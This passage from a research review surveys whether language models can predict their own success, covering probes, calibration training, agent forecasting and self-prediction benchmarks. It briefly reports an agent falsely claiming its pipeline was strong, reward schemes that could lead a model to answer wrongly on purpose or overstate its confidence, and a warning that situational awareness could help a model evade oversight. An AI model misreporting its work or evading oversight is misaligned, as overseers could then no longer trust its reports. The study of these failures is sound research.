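P(IK) also rises when the prompt contains information that helps answer the question. For the question about the rodeo hall of fame, it rose from 18% to 78% when Kadavath and colleagues put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame in front of the question. The model had seen no such articles during its P(IK) training. Across TriviaQA, adding the relevant article raised the average P(IK), and short articles raised it more than long ones, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

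A test with hints to GSM8K problems makes it unlikely that P(IK) rises whenever there is more text, a possibility that the rodeo question alone leaves open. One hint, for a problem about how many points a school class still needs for a trip, works out each pupil's points step by step and arrives at the answer, 145. Kadavath and colleagues cut such hints off at different places and found that P(IK) generally rose as they showed more of the solution. They also tried bad hints, which were solutions by the 52-billion-parameter model that ended in a wrong answer, and irrelevant hints, which belonged to other problems.

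Bad hints led to a lower P(IK) than good ones, though the models were, in the paper's words, "partially fooled". This isn't surprising, because models have trouble spotting their own mistakes, as with P(True). Irrelevant hints lowered P(IK). The version trained on four tasks responded to hints more consistently than the one trained only on trivia.

Kadavath and colleagues take these results as a sign that the way models store facts is connected to the way they use information in a prompt. P(IK) evidently reflects more than the topic of the question. But an article that contains the answer or a worked solution makes a question easier for every model, so a model that had only learned to judge how hard a prompt is for models in general would respond in the same way.

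### Two models and the questions only one can answer

The general difficulty of the questions could explain all the results so far, because each result compares a model's predictions only with that model's own accuracy. Kadavath and colleagues addressed this in one experiment by comparing two 12-billion-parameter models with the same architecture but different training text. Model A was trained on four repetitions of a high-quality dataset, while model B was trained on one copy of that dataset and a larger amount of lower-quality web text.

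After P(IK) training on trivia, the two models got mostly the same test questions right. The informative ones were the 650 that only A answered correctly and the 826 that only B did. These were the average predictions:

| | Questions only A gets right | Questions only B gets right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A's average P(IK) | 46.3% | 40.8% |
| B's average P(IK) | 40.9% | 47.7% |

Each model gave a higher P(IK) to the questions that it could answer, by 5.5 points for A and 6.8 for B. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have given higher scores to the same set of questions. Chance in the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the gaps. The standard deviation of a score between 0 and 1 is at most 0.5, so the standard error of each gap is at most 2.6 points.

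The gaps are real but small. Both models gave an average P(IK) below 50% to questions they got right and above 40% to questions they got wrong. If the scores in each set followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 points, a gap of 6 points would correspond to an AUROC of about 0.58. The AUROC on all trivia questions together was about 0.87, so most of what P(IK) had learned applied to both models.

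The experiment also leaves open where the model-specific part comes from. A's P(IK) training used A's record of right and wrong answers. If that record showed that A was good at geography and bad at sport, anyone who studied it could make the same predictions without access to A's internal state.

In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues therefore trained each model, A and B, to predict its own success and, separately, the other's. This gave both models the same evidence about each target, as in the crossed comparison described earlier.

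| AUROC | Predicting A's success | Predicting B's success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Starting from A | 0.8633 | 0.8460 |
| Starting from B | 0.8631 | 0.8717 |

Model B predicted B's success better than model A did, by 0.026, but A had no advantage over B in predicting A's success. The results were similar when only questions where the two models differed were included. Kadavath and colleagues call the results "mixed but encouraging".

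Both models may benefit from predicting themselves, even though only B shows an advantage. Under the formula given earlier, the bonus for predicting oneself is 0.013. B would also have to be the better predictor in general by about the same amount, which would cancel A's bonus when both predict A. This is plausible because B answered more of the disputed questions correctly. But the formula can fit any four numbers, so fitting these four doesn't confirm the explanation. B may have done well for some unrelated reason.

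The paper's only direct test of whether a model's predictions reflect self-knowledge or the general difficulty of the questions gives weak evidence for self-knowledge. The test used one pair of models and one set of questions. It may also understate the effect, because A and B were trained on much of the same text and differed little.

### Reading the prediction from a model's activations

Most later work leaves the model unchanged and trains only a small classifier, called a probe, on its hidden states. *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) adapts P(IK) in this way for models that answer questions about images. Its classifier takes as input the last layer's hidden state just before the model would begin its answer. Because the model doesn't change, a probe can only find information that the model had already computed. The prediction comes from the probe rather than from the model, so a successful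 probe shows that the model has information its reports could use, but doesn't show that they use it.

Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, used a very simple probe on six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They averaged the hidden states for questions that the model got right ($\mu_{\text{true}}$) and for those it got wrong ($\mu_{\text{false}}$), and took the difference $w = \mu_{\text{true}} - \mu_{\text{false}}$ as a direction. A new question's score is its position along that direction:

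$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages. For comparison, they trained a predictor that saw only the text of the question, in the form of 3,072 numbers computed by a separate OpenAI model. Both methods learned from trivia questions. Two of the six models had the following AUROCs:

| Test questions | Mistral 7B: text | Mistral 7B: hidden state | Llama 3.3 70B: text | Llama 3.3 70B: hidden state |
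| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TriviaQA | 0.846 | 0.796 | 0.759 | 0.826 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.673 | 0.760 | 0.583 | 0.708 |
| Countries of cities | 0.710 | 0.880 | 0.672 | 0.880 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.493 | 0.782 | 0.449 | 0.835 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.638 | 0.645 | 0.568 | 0.770 |
| GSM8K | 0.559 | 0.579 | 0.573 | 0.499 |

On trivia, the text predictor was better for five of the six models, but on the next four sets, the hidden-state predictor was better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain information about the model's abilities that the text lacks. However, the two predictors also used different types of classifier, and the simple direction used on the hidden states may carry over to new tasks better than a more flexible method. Neither method worked on GSM8K. Some models replied "I don't know" to certain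 questions, and those questions had even lower scores than the ones they answered incorrectly.

A probe's advantage depends on the baseline it is compared with. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026), a probe had an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether a model's program would pass its tests, against 0.657 for prompt length. But length is a weak baseline. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) also tested a predictor that used the words of the problem, weighted by rarity. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on programming problems, the AUROC was 0.61 for length, 0.84 for the words and 0.90 for the probe. For a DeepSeek model of the same size, the words did slightly better than the probe (0.83 against 0.81).

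*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) shows how a probe can mislead. If a test combines easy questions about the past with questions about events after the model's training ended, a probe can do well by detecting that a question mentions 2025. The paper's remedy is to add obscure older questions that the model gets wrong, and to count only how far a probe's accuracy exceeds the accuracy possible from the prompt's visible features alone. Seo and colleagues propose a similar subtraction and find that existing methods rely heavily on features of the question.

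Lugoloobi and colleagues also separated difficulty for people from difficulty for the model. They used about 4,000 problems from American school mathematics contests, whose difficulty is known from students' results, and measured each model's success rate from 5 or 50 attempts. Probes on the hidden states predicted both, with a rank correlation of 0.83–0.87 for human difficulty and 0.40–0.64 for the model's success rate. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the human ratings did. Hidden states therefore contain information about difficulty beyond which problems people find hard. This does not show that the extra information is specific to one model, because problems that are hard for one language model may be hard for others too.

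These probes became less accurate as the model reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe still reached 0.76 at high effort, so some of the information was present but harder to extract. Some was plausibly missing too, because a model may find or lose the solution while writing a long chain of thought, and its state before the first token can't reflect that. This limits how far the 2022 results on quick trivia answers apply to models that reason before answering.

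Comparing right and wrong answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with hidden states from the beginning of an answer, before the model had stated its result, and found that they still carried some information about whether the answer would be right. Across different questions, the hidden states did not beat every predictor that used the visible text. The information that remained is about how a particular attempt is going, so it differs from P(IK), which is the chance of success before any attempt.

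Such probes may also detect the model's opinion of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which four models with up to 14 billion parameters endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Probes trained to detect correctness often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Such a probe fails when the model is confidently wrong, which is when a check would be most useful.

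### Repeating the crossed design

Two later studies repeated the comparison between models. *Generalized Correctness Models* includes "answerless predictors", a version of P(IK) in which a model learns from about 10,000 exam questions to predict whether it or another model will answer correctly. The paper reports AUROCs for three pairs. The last column gives the bonus for self-prediction, calculated as for models A and B.

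| Pair | Each predicting itself | Each predicting the other | Bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B (2022, trivia) | 0.863, 0.872 | 0.846, 0.863 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B | 0.763, 0.747 | 0.753, 0.732 | 0.013 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B | 0.730, 0.728 | 0.703, 0.737 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.719, 0.756 | 0.714, 0.751 | 0.005 |

The paper concludes that models have no consistent advantage in predicting themselves. The accuracy results support this, since the advantage is slightly below zero for the two largest models. In AUROC, the advantage is positive for every pair, but with about 3,500 test questions, a single AUROC is uncertain by about 0.01. Any advantage is tiny compared with what models have in common. A predictor trained on the records of eight models was about 2 percentage points more accurate than one trained only on the target's record, even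 without seeing any answers.

Ashuach and colleagues repeated the design with probes. For each target model, they trained one probe on its own hidden states and others on the hidden states of different models reading the same questions. Over all questions, the probe on the target's own hidden states had a significant advantage only for Gemma-2-9B, of about 0.02 on factual questions. Gemma-2-9B's hidden states were usually also the best outside source for predicting the other models, so its advantage probably reflects better representations in general.

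As in 2022, the results changed on questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Ashuach and colleagues trained the probes on all questions and restricted only the test to these. On TriviaQA, each of four models predicted its own correctness better than the best outside model did, by 0.015 to 0.034 in AUROC. There was no such advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions was near zero in early layers and grew in later ones. They suggest that the later layers reflect whether the model has retrieved a fact from memory, which depends on what that model has learned, while the difficulty of a mathematical problem lies mostly in its structure.

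Testing on disputed questions exaggerates the advantage compared with ordinary use. This is because the outside model's chances of success are normally a useful guide to the target's, but are always misleading on these questions. Still, there would be no difference if hidden states reflected only general difficulty, so at least one model in each pair must have information specific to itself. For factual questions, this agrees with the small gaps between A and B. Over all questions, where the models usually succeed or fail together, another model's hidden states are about as useful as the model's own.

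## Stated confidence in chat and agent models since 2022

Kadavath and colleagues read a model's confidence from its token probabilities or from an output head they trained. People who use a chat assistant usually can't see either, but they can ask the model how sure it is. Its reply, such as "90%", is generated text like any other, so it can differ from the model's internal probabilities.

In 2022, Lin, Hilton and Evans fine-tuned GPT-3 to state its confidence, using its measured accuracy as the target. OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report showed that the pretrained model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well, but that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. The same year, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that the confidence RLHF models stated in writing was better calibrated than their token probabilities.

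### One question, three measures of confidence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for the day and month of Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 03-07, 15-06 and 01-01. All three are wrong, since his birthday is in autumn.

One measure of the model's confidence in "03-07" is the probability it gives the answer's tokens. If it gives "03" a probability of 10%, the hyphen 100% and "07" 12%, the whole answer has a probability of $0.10 \times 1 \times 0.12$, or 1.2%. Some experimenters average the token probabilities instead, which gives 41% here, mostly because of the hyphen's 100%.

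Another measure is agreement among repeated samples. The three real attempts all differ, so each date has a share of one third, the lowest possible with three samples. Thirty samples would show more clearly how little the model knows. If the model answers immediately and in a fixed format, the share of "03-07" approaches the product of the token probabilities as the number of samples grows. With a chain of thought $r$ before the answer $y$, the two measures come apart:

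$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\,P(y \mid x, r)$$

Repeated sampling produces a new chain of thought $r$ each time, so the frequency of an answer $y$ to a question $x$ estimates $P(y \mid x)$. Token probabilities read after a single chain give only $P(y \mid x, r)$, the probability of the answer given that chain. If the chain ends with "so it must be 3 July", the tokens of "03-07" will have a probability close to 1, however arbitrary the reasoning was.

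The third measure is a percentage the model writes with its answer, such as "90%". A model that has no information about the birthday should write about 0.3%, or one in 365.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) note in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* that token probabilities are often unavailable for commercial models and that sampling requires running the model many times, while a written percentage takes little computation and works with any model. Agreement between samples, like P(True), can miss misconceptions, because the model may repeat them in every sample. *Verbalized Confidence Triggers Self-Verification* (2025) combines two of the measures by fine-tuning a model to write a confidence based on how consistent its sampled answers are.

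Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured two of these on the same answers from Qwen2.5-7B, which they had trained by reinforcement learning to answer HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model got 63.0% right. Its written confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 and a calibration error of 0.37, the same scores it would get by writing "100%" every time. The average token probability of the answer was just as badly calibrated (0.36), but it had an AUROC of 0.72, so it contained some information about which answers were right. But for Gemini on questions about tables, stated confidence discriminated far better than P(True), so neither method is reliably better.

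### Reasoning models

Reasoning models write especially long chains of thought, in which they may try alternatives and check their work. Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters each to ordinary assistants built on the same underlying models. Each model answered questions from six sets and chose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model was better on calibration error, Brier score and AUROC.

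Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was less accurate than GLM-4 (57.0% against 64.0%), but it had a lower calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643).

Discrimination improved less on hard exam questions. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a test of graduate-level knowledge, the reasoning model R1-Distill-Qwen had a much better Brier score than Qwen2.5-Instruct (0.305 against 0.416). It was less overconfident, but its stated confidence still barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.537 against 0.522 for Qwen2.5-Instruct.

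In the three exceptions among the 36 comparisons, the ordinary assistant had the higher AUROC. Yoon and colleagues found that these assistants stated 95% confidence when their own result was among the options and 85% when it wasn't and they had to pick the nearest one. The researchers call this an unearned advantage. But a result that matches none of the options is good evidence of a mistake, so a model that lowers its confidence for this reason is using relevant information about its own work.

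To see where the improvement came from, Yoon and colleagues cut off chains of thought at different points and asked for an answer and a confidence at each. Reasoning models became steadily better calibrated along the chain, while ordinary assistants did not. In one example, the model gave the correct answer, Cleisthenes, at every point, but its confidence fell when it considered Pericles and rose again when it rejected him. Telling models to reason about their confidence helped little, but solved examples that explored alternatives improved calibration in ordinary assistants too. Anyone reading the chain can also see alternatives being considered and rejected, so this kind of improvement doesn't require privileged access.

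Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions and found that stated confidence was often above 85% even for wrong answers. More reasoning effort made the models more overconfident, especially on the questions they got wrong.

Much of this is compatible with the other study, because a reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary assistant and still be overconfident. The effect of longer reasoning is harder to reconcile. One possible explanation is that the questions a model still gets wrong at high effort are more misleading than those it gets wrong at low effort. That would raise its confidence on wrong answers, but wouldn't by itself make it more overconfident overall.

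Mei and colleagues also showed a model the first chain of thought and asked it to look for flaws before giving a confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made it worse for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All these models date from early 2025 or earlier, and later models may differ.

### Grading and "I don't know"

A model can also express low confidence by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of grading discourages this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". A random guess at someone's birthday, for example, earns an average of 1/365 of a point. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but this may be less than it gave for a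 fair answer containing false statements.

Their proposal is to state a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for each wrong answer. An answer with probability $p$ of being right then has the expected score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. A model that is 60% sure should therefore answer under the first rule and decline under the other two. By varying $t$, one could test whether a model acts on well-calibrated confidence without asking it for a number.

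OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The last two rows are calculated from the published percentages.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Right, among questions answered | 46% | 24% |
| Score per 100 questions, 1 point off per error | −4 | −51 |

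o4-mini is more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. If gpt-5-thinking-mini knew about as much as o4-mini and declined questions at random, it would have got about 12% right instead of 22%, so it probably declined mostly the questions it would have got wrong. It still answered too often for a threshold of 50%, because it scored −4 and would have scored zero by declining every question.

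The two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them doesn't show that grading caused the difference. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best strategy under the usual grading and show that this grading is common, but they don't train the same model under two grading schemes. Damani and colleagues came closer to that experiment by changing the reward during training.

### Training with a reward for calibration

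Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The written confidence doesn't affect this reward, so the model has no reason to make it accurate. Damani and colleagues added a Brier penalty. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

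$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2$$

The expected reward has slope $2(p-q)$ with respect to the stated confidence $q$, so it is highest when $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. The expected reward is then $p^2$, which is higher for answers more likely to be correct. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct and stating that probability as its confidence.

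Other rewards can encourage a model to answer wrongly on purpose. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic score to train confidence in an existing answer. If that score replaced the Brier penalty above, an honest answer with a 50% chance of being right would receive $0.5 + \log 0.5$, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0% would receive 0, which is higher.

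*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) points out that two other published rewards don't necessarily lead to calibration. One of them penalises the absolute gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. The problem is easiest to see without the smoothing. If an answer had a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty would be 0.42 for stating 70% confidence but only 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to overstate its confidence.

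Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, once with the usual reward and once with the Brier penalty. They also tested both versions on six other sets of questions.

| | Usual reward | With Brier penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: calibration error | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| Six other sets: accuracy | 53.9% | 56.2% |
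| Six other sets: calibration error | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Six other sets: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Calibration and discrimination both improved, and accuracy barely fell. But on HotpotQA, most of the improvement in the Brier score, from 0.37 to 0.21, came from lower confidence overall, since a model that got 62.1% of answers right and always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.235.

Some of the discrimination on HotpotQA may also come from a simple cue. The researchers had removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of the questions, and a model could learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing, as an outside reader could. The AUROC of 0.68 on the other question sets is harder to explain this way.

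The new reward improved calibration more than instructions to think about uncertainty did. These instructions lowered the calibration error of the model trained with the usual reward only from 0.37 to 0.34 on HotpotQA. The model trained with the Brier penalty had an error of 0.09 even without reasoning about uncertainty.

Damani and colleagues also trained a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B to judge the first model's answers. Its AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.66, close to the 0.69 of the first model when it judged its own answers. In a separate training run on mathematics, the second copy did better (0.78 against 0.67), though the self-judging model caught up after some preliminary fine-tuning. Judging its own answers therefore gave the model little or no advantage, but the second copy started from the same pretrained model and may have shared some of its knowledge.

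*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that, after calibration training, a model expressed low confidence in most of the answers it still got wrong. The paper suggests that the pretrained model already had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and that training taught it to put this into words. This explanation would fit the gap between token probabilities and written confidence on HotpotQA.

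On unfamiliar questions, Damani and colleagues' model could still give high confidence to several contradictory answers. It might, for instance, give 60% to each of two different birthdays for the same person. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even in models trained with this reward, written confidence clustered on a few values, and the same values appeared for both right and wrong answers. The paper proposes reading the confidence from the model in a form that training can adjust directly, instead of sampling it as text.

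### Forecasting success on longer tasks

An AI agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, such as reading files, editing code and running commands. It can estimate its chance of success before it starts, during the work and at the end. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that, for single questions, estimates made before reasoning and after answering measure different things, as P(IK) and P(True) do.

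Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, began by asking Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks. The models attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task while estimating. All the models were overconfident, but most had an AUROC above chance, meaning they tended to give higher estimates for tasks they solved than for tasks they failed. Claude was the only family in which more capable models were both less overconfident and better at distinguishing the two.

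In a second experiment, the models could accept or decline each of nine tasks in a row, earning $1 for each success and losing $1 for each failure. They saw the result of every task they accepted. Half the tasks were solvable, so accepting every task would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted 80% of the solvable tasks and 40% of the others would earn an average of 20 cents per task offered.

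All the models continued to predict success more than half the time, but the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 earned much more as they gained experience. This was mainly because they accepted fewer tasks; they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they would complete and which they would fail. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the tasks by the fifth offer, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. All the models' decisions were consistent with their stated probabilities, which suggests that those probabilities had some connection to what the models did.

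This experiment can't show whether a model knows its own abilities. Barkan and colleagues drew the solvable tasks from those that all the original models had solved and the rest from those that all had failed. A model could therefore have made perfect decisions by knowing only which tasks are hard for language models in general.

The third experiment used 499 software problems from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls per problem. Ten OpenAI and Anthropic models estimated their chance of success after every call. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. At the end, only four of the ten models were significantly better than after their first call at distinguishing problems they would solve from those they would not. The Sonnet models first improved at this, because their confidence rose quickly on problems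 they would go on to solve. They then got worse as their confidence slowly rose on the other problems too. Reasoning models did no better than the rest.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, tested newer models on 100 harder software problems from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35% of them, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%. A separate copy of the same model estimated the chance of success from either the problem before any work, the work so far or the finished code. In one version, the experimenters told it to search the finished code for bugs first.

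| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after it | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after a search for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |
| Calibration error before the work | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.38 |
| Calibration error after it | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Calibration error after a search for bugs | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.24 |

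Estimates made after seeing the finished code separated successes from failures no better than estimates made before the work, and possibly worse, though with 100 problems the differences could be due to chance. In one case, the model first estimated a 45% chance of success because the solution depended on an exact setting name that would be hard to know without a reference. After seeing plausible code, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the code failed.

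Searching for bugs improved calibration for all three models. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the search lowered confidence by about the same amount on successes and failures, so confidence was no better at distinguishing them. For the other two, confidence fell more on failures, but again the difference could be due to chance.

The estimates made during the work show the difference between calibration and discrimination even more clearly. Between a quarter of the way and halfway through, Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% to 37%, closer to its success rate of 27%. The estimates fell for both successes and failures. Calibration error fell from 0.31 to 0.19, but AUROC also fell, from 0.62 to 0.52.

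Barkan and colleagues instead saw confidence rise in Claude Sonnet models. In their experiment, the agent itself gave the estimates, whereas here a separate copy gave them after reading a record of the work. The problems were also harder and the models newer, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

Kaddour and colleagues also had GPT-5.2-Codex and Gemini 3 Pro judge each other's code. Both models rated GPT's code higher, and GPT did solve more problems. GPT gave its own code an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave GPT's code 91% and its own 72%. The formula for crossed comparisons gives a self-preference of only 2 percentage points. Applied to AUROC, the same formula gives an advantage of 0.09 for judging one's own code, but with 25 cases this could easily be chance.

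Longer research tasks can produce even larger errors. *ResearchGym* (2026) describes an agent trying to improve a learning algorithm that wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" without having compared its results with those of the existing method. Its average score was about 17, while the existing method's was 3,395.

Training may help agents as it helped with single questions. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) sets a target for such training, which is that the stated confidence at every step should match the probability that the whole task will succeed. The paper also warns against scoring all steps together. Suppose successful runs take 10 steps and failed ones take 30. An agent that lowers its confidence by the same amount at every step will have lower average confidence in failed runs. Its AUROC over all steps will be above 0.5, even though its confidence at any given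 step is the same in runs that will succeed and runs that will fail.

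## Asking models to predict their next output without training them for it

A model's reply to a prompt depends only on the model and the prompt, unlike an agent's success at a task, which also depends on the task. Researchers have asked models to predict their own replies without training them to do so. This shows what information about their own outputs models can already use, before they learn from records of those outputs.

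### The Situational Awareness Dataset

*Me, Myself, and AI* (Laine, Chughtai and colleagues, 2024) presented the Situational Awareness Dataset, which measures a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. This account relies on two later papers, one by Binder and colleagues, who tested GPT-4o on the dataset, and Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which summarises several of its tasks. Binder and colleagues warn that a model that can work out how people are evaluating and deploying it might use this knowledge to get around their oversight.

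The dataset also covers abilities other than self-prediction. One task tests whether a model recognises text it wrote earlier, and some models did so clearly more often than chance. In another, the model is given a situation where two decision rules apply equally well and must predict which one it would follow. According to Lindsey, every model was only marginally above chance on this task.

Predict Tokens is the task closest to the even-or-odd question described earlier. The model has to say what it would output if it received a certain prompt, and the correct answer is whatever it does output when given that prompt. In an invented example, the prompt is "Name a river in Europe". "Danube" would be the correct prediction for a model that answers "Danube" and wrong for one that answers "Rhine", although both are rivers in Europe.

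Lindsey writes that several models, including Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4, did "somewhat well" at predicting their outputs. Binder and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 0.26 on Predict Tokens, or 0.27 with an additional prompt about the model's situation. It scored 0.47 on the whole dataset, or 0.50 with that prompt.

Binder and colleagues report neither the chance level nor the most-common-answer baseline for this task, so it is hard to say whether 0.26 is good. That score would be about chance if each question had four equally likely options, but impressive if the model had to name one word out of thousands. GPT-4o could do better, since its score rose to 0.41 after training on self-prediction.

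### Comparison with a constant guess

Binder and colleagues reported baselines for their own questions, which asked about properties such as the second character of an output or whether a number is even. Before any training on this task, GPT-4o predicted 32.6% of these properties correctly, barely better than always guessing the most common answer. The other models did no better than that guess. When Llama 70B had to predict the second character of the next animal in a sequence, its predicted probabilities differed from the actual ones by 23 percentage points on average.

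They also checked whether each model's predictions matched its own behaviour better than they matched another model's. For most models there was no notable difference, so the predictions may have been plausible guesses about what any model would write. Only GPT-4o and Llama 70B made predictions that matched their own outputs best.

These results may understate what the models could do, because untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions. They typically replied that a language model can't predict what it would have said. Binder and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so that a model couldn't change its score by choosing which questions to answer. But a model that refused half the questions and scored 32.6% overall would have been right on about 65% of those it answered, which might have been well above the baseline for those questions.

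Blandfort and Pawar asked newer models similar questions and also measured their accuracy before training.

| Untrained model | Accuracy | Most-common-answer baseline | Difference in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 45.8% | 43.2% | +2.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% | 42.6% | −8.4 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 52.9% | 38.7% | +14.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 62.2% | 38.4% | +23.8 |

So the 2024 finding no longer holds for every model. Gemma and DeepSeek beat the constant guess by a wide margin, but Llama barely beat it and Qwen did worse.

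A model that predicts its own outputs better than a constant guess must be using the prompt, but it can do this without information about itself. In these tests, one property the model predicts is whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be among certain options. A capable model can solve the question and check whether the right answer is among those options. Its prediction will usually be correct for itself and for any other model that gets the question right.

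A broader benchmark also finds that models not trained to predict their own behaviour have some ability to do so, but not much. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, tested 18 models on nine kinds of question about their own behaviour. They subtracted the score of a simple rule, such as always giving the most common answer or the average rate, from each model's score. A difference of 0 means the model did no better than the rule, and 1 is the maximum. The best model, DeepSeek-V3.1, averaged 0.147.

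In one of their examples, they asked Claude Opus 4.7 how likely its solution to a short programming problem was to call any of a list of built-in Python functions. The model answered 92%, reasoning that programmers would almost always use `max()` for this problem. But only one of its five solutions called a function on the list. Even with so few solutions, that would almost never happen if the true rate were 92%. The model had given a reasonable account of how people usually write such code, but its own solutions didn't follow that pattern.

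The score for this question is 1 minus the squared error, or $1 - (0.92 - 0.20)^2 \approx 0.48$. A reply of 50% requires no knowledge of the model or the problem but would have scored 0.91, so Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a simple rule.

### The two prediction tasks in Introspect-Bench

*Me, Myself, and π*, a workshop paper by Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (March 2026), reports that leading models have privileged access to their own behaviour without any training for it. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has 796 test items across four tasks. In two of the tasks, the model predicts its own output. In the other two it works backwards, either identifying which prompt led to a text or guessing a secret word from clues.

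In the k-th word task, the model is given a creative writing request and must, without reasoning beforehand, predict the first, second or third word of the answer it would give at temperature 0. (The paper's main text says k goes up to 10, but its appendix says 3.) If the model's story begins "The old keeper climbed", the correct prediction for the second word is "old". The prediction must match the word exactly, except for capitals and punctuation.

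The ethical-dilemma task asks for a prediction about something further ahead. The model reads a dilemma with two possible actions, A and B, and has to predict which it would favour after reasoning step by step, but without doing that reasoning. The experimenters obtain three pairs of probabilities:

- $p$, the average over ten runs in which the model reasons before giving its probabilities for A and B
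- $p'$, the average over ten runs in which it predicts, without reasoning, what it would conclude after reasoning
- $p^*$, the model's immediate answer to the dilemma, with no mention of a later conclusion

They measure how far a pair $q$ is from the result of reasoning with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = p_A \log\frac{p_A}{q_A} + p_B \log\frac{p_B}{q_B}$$

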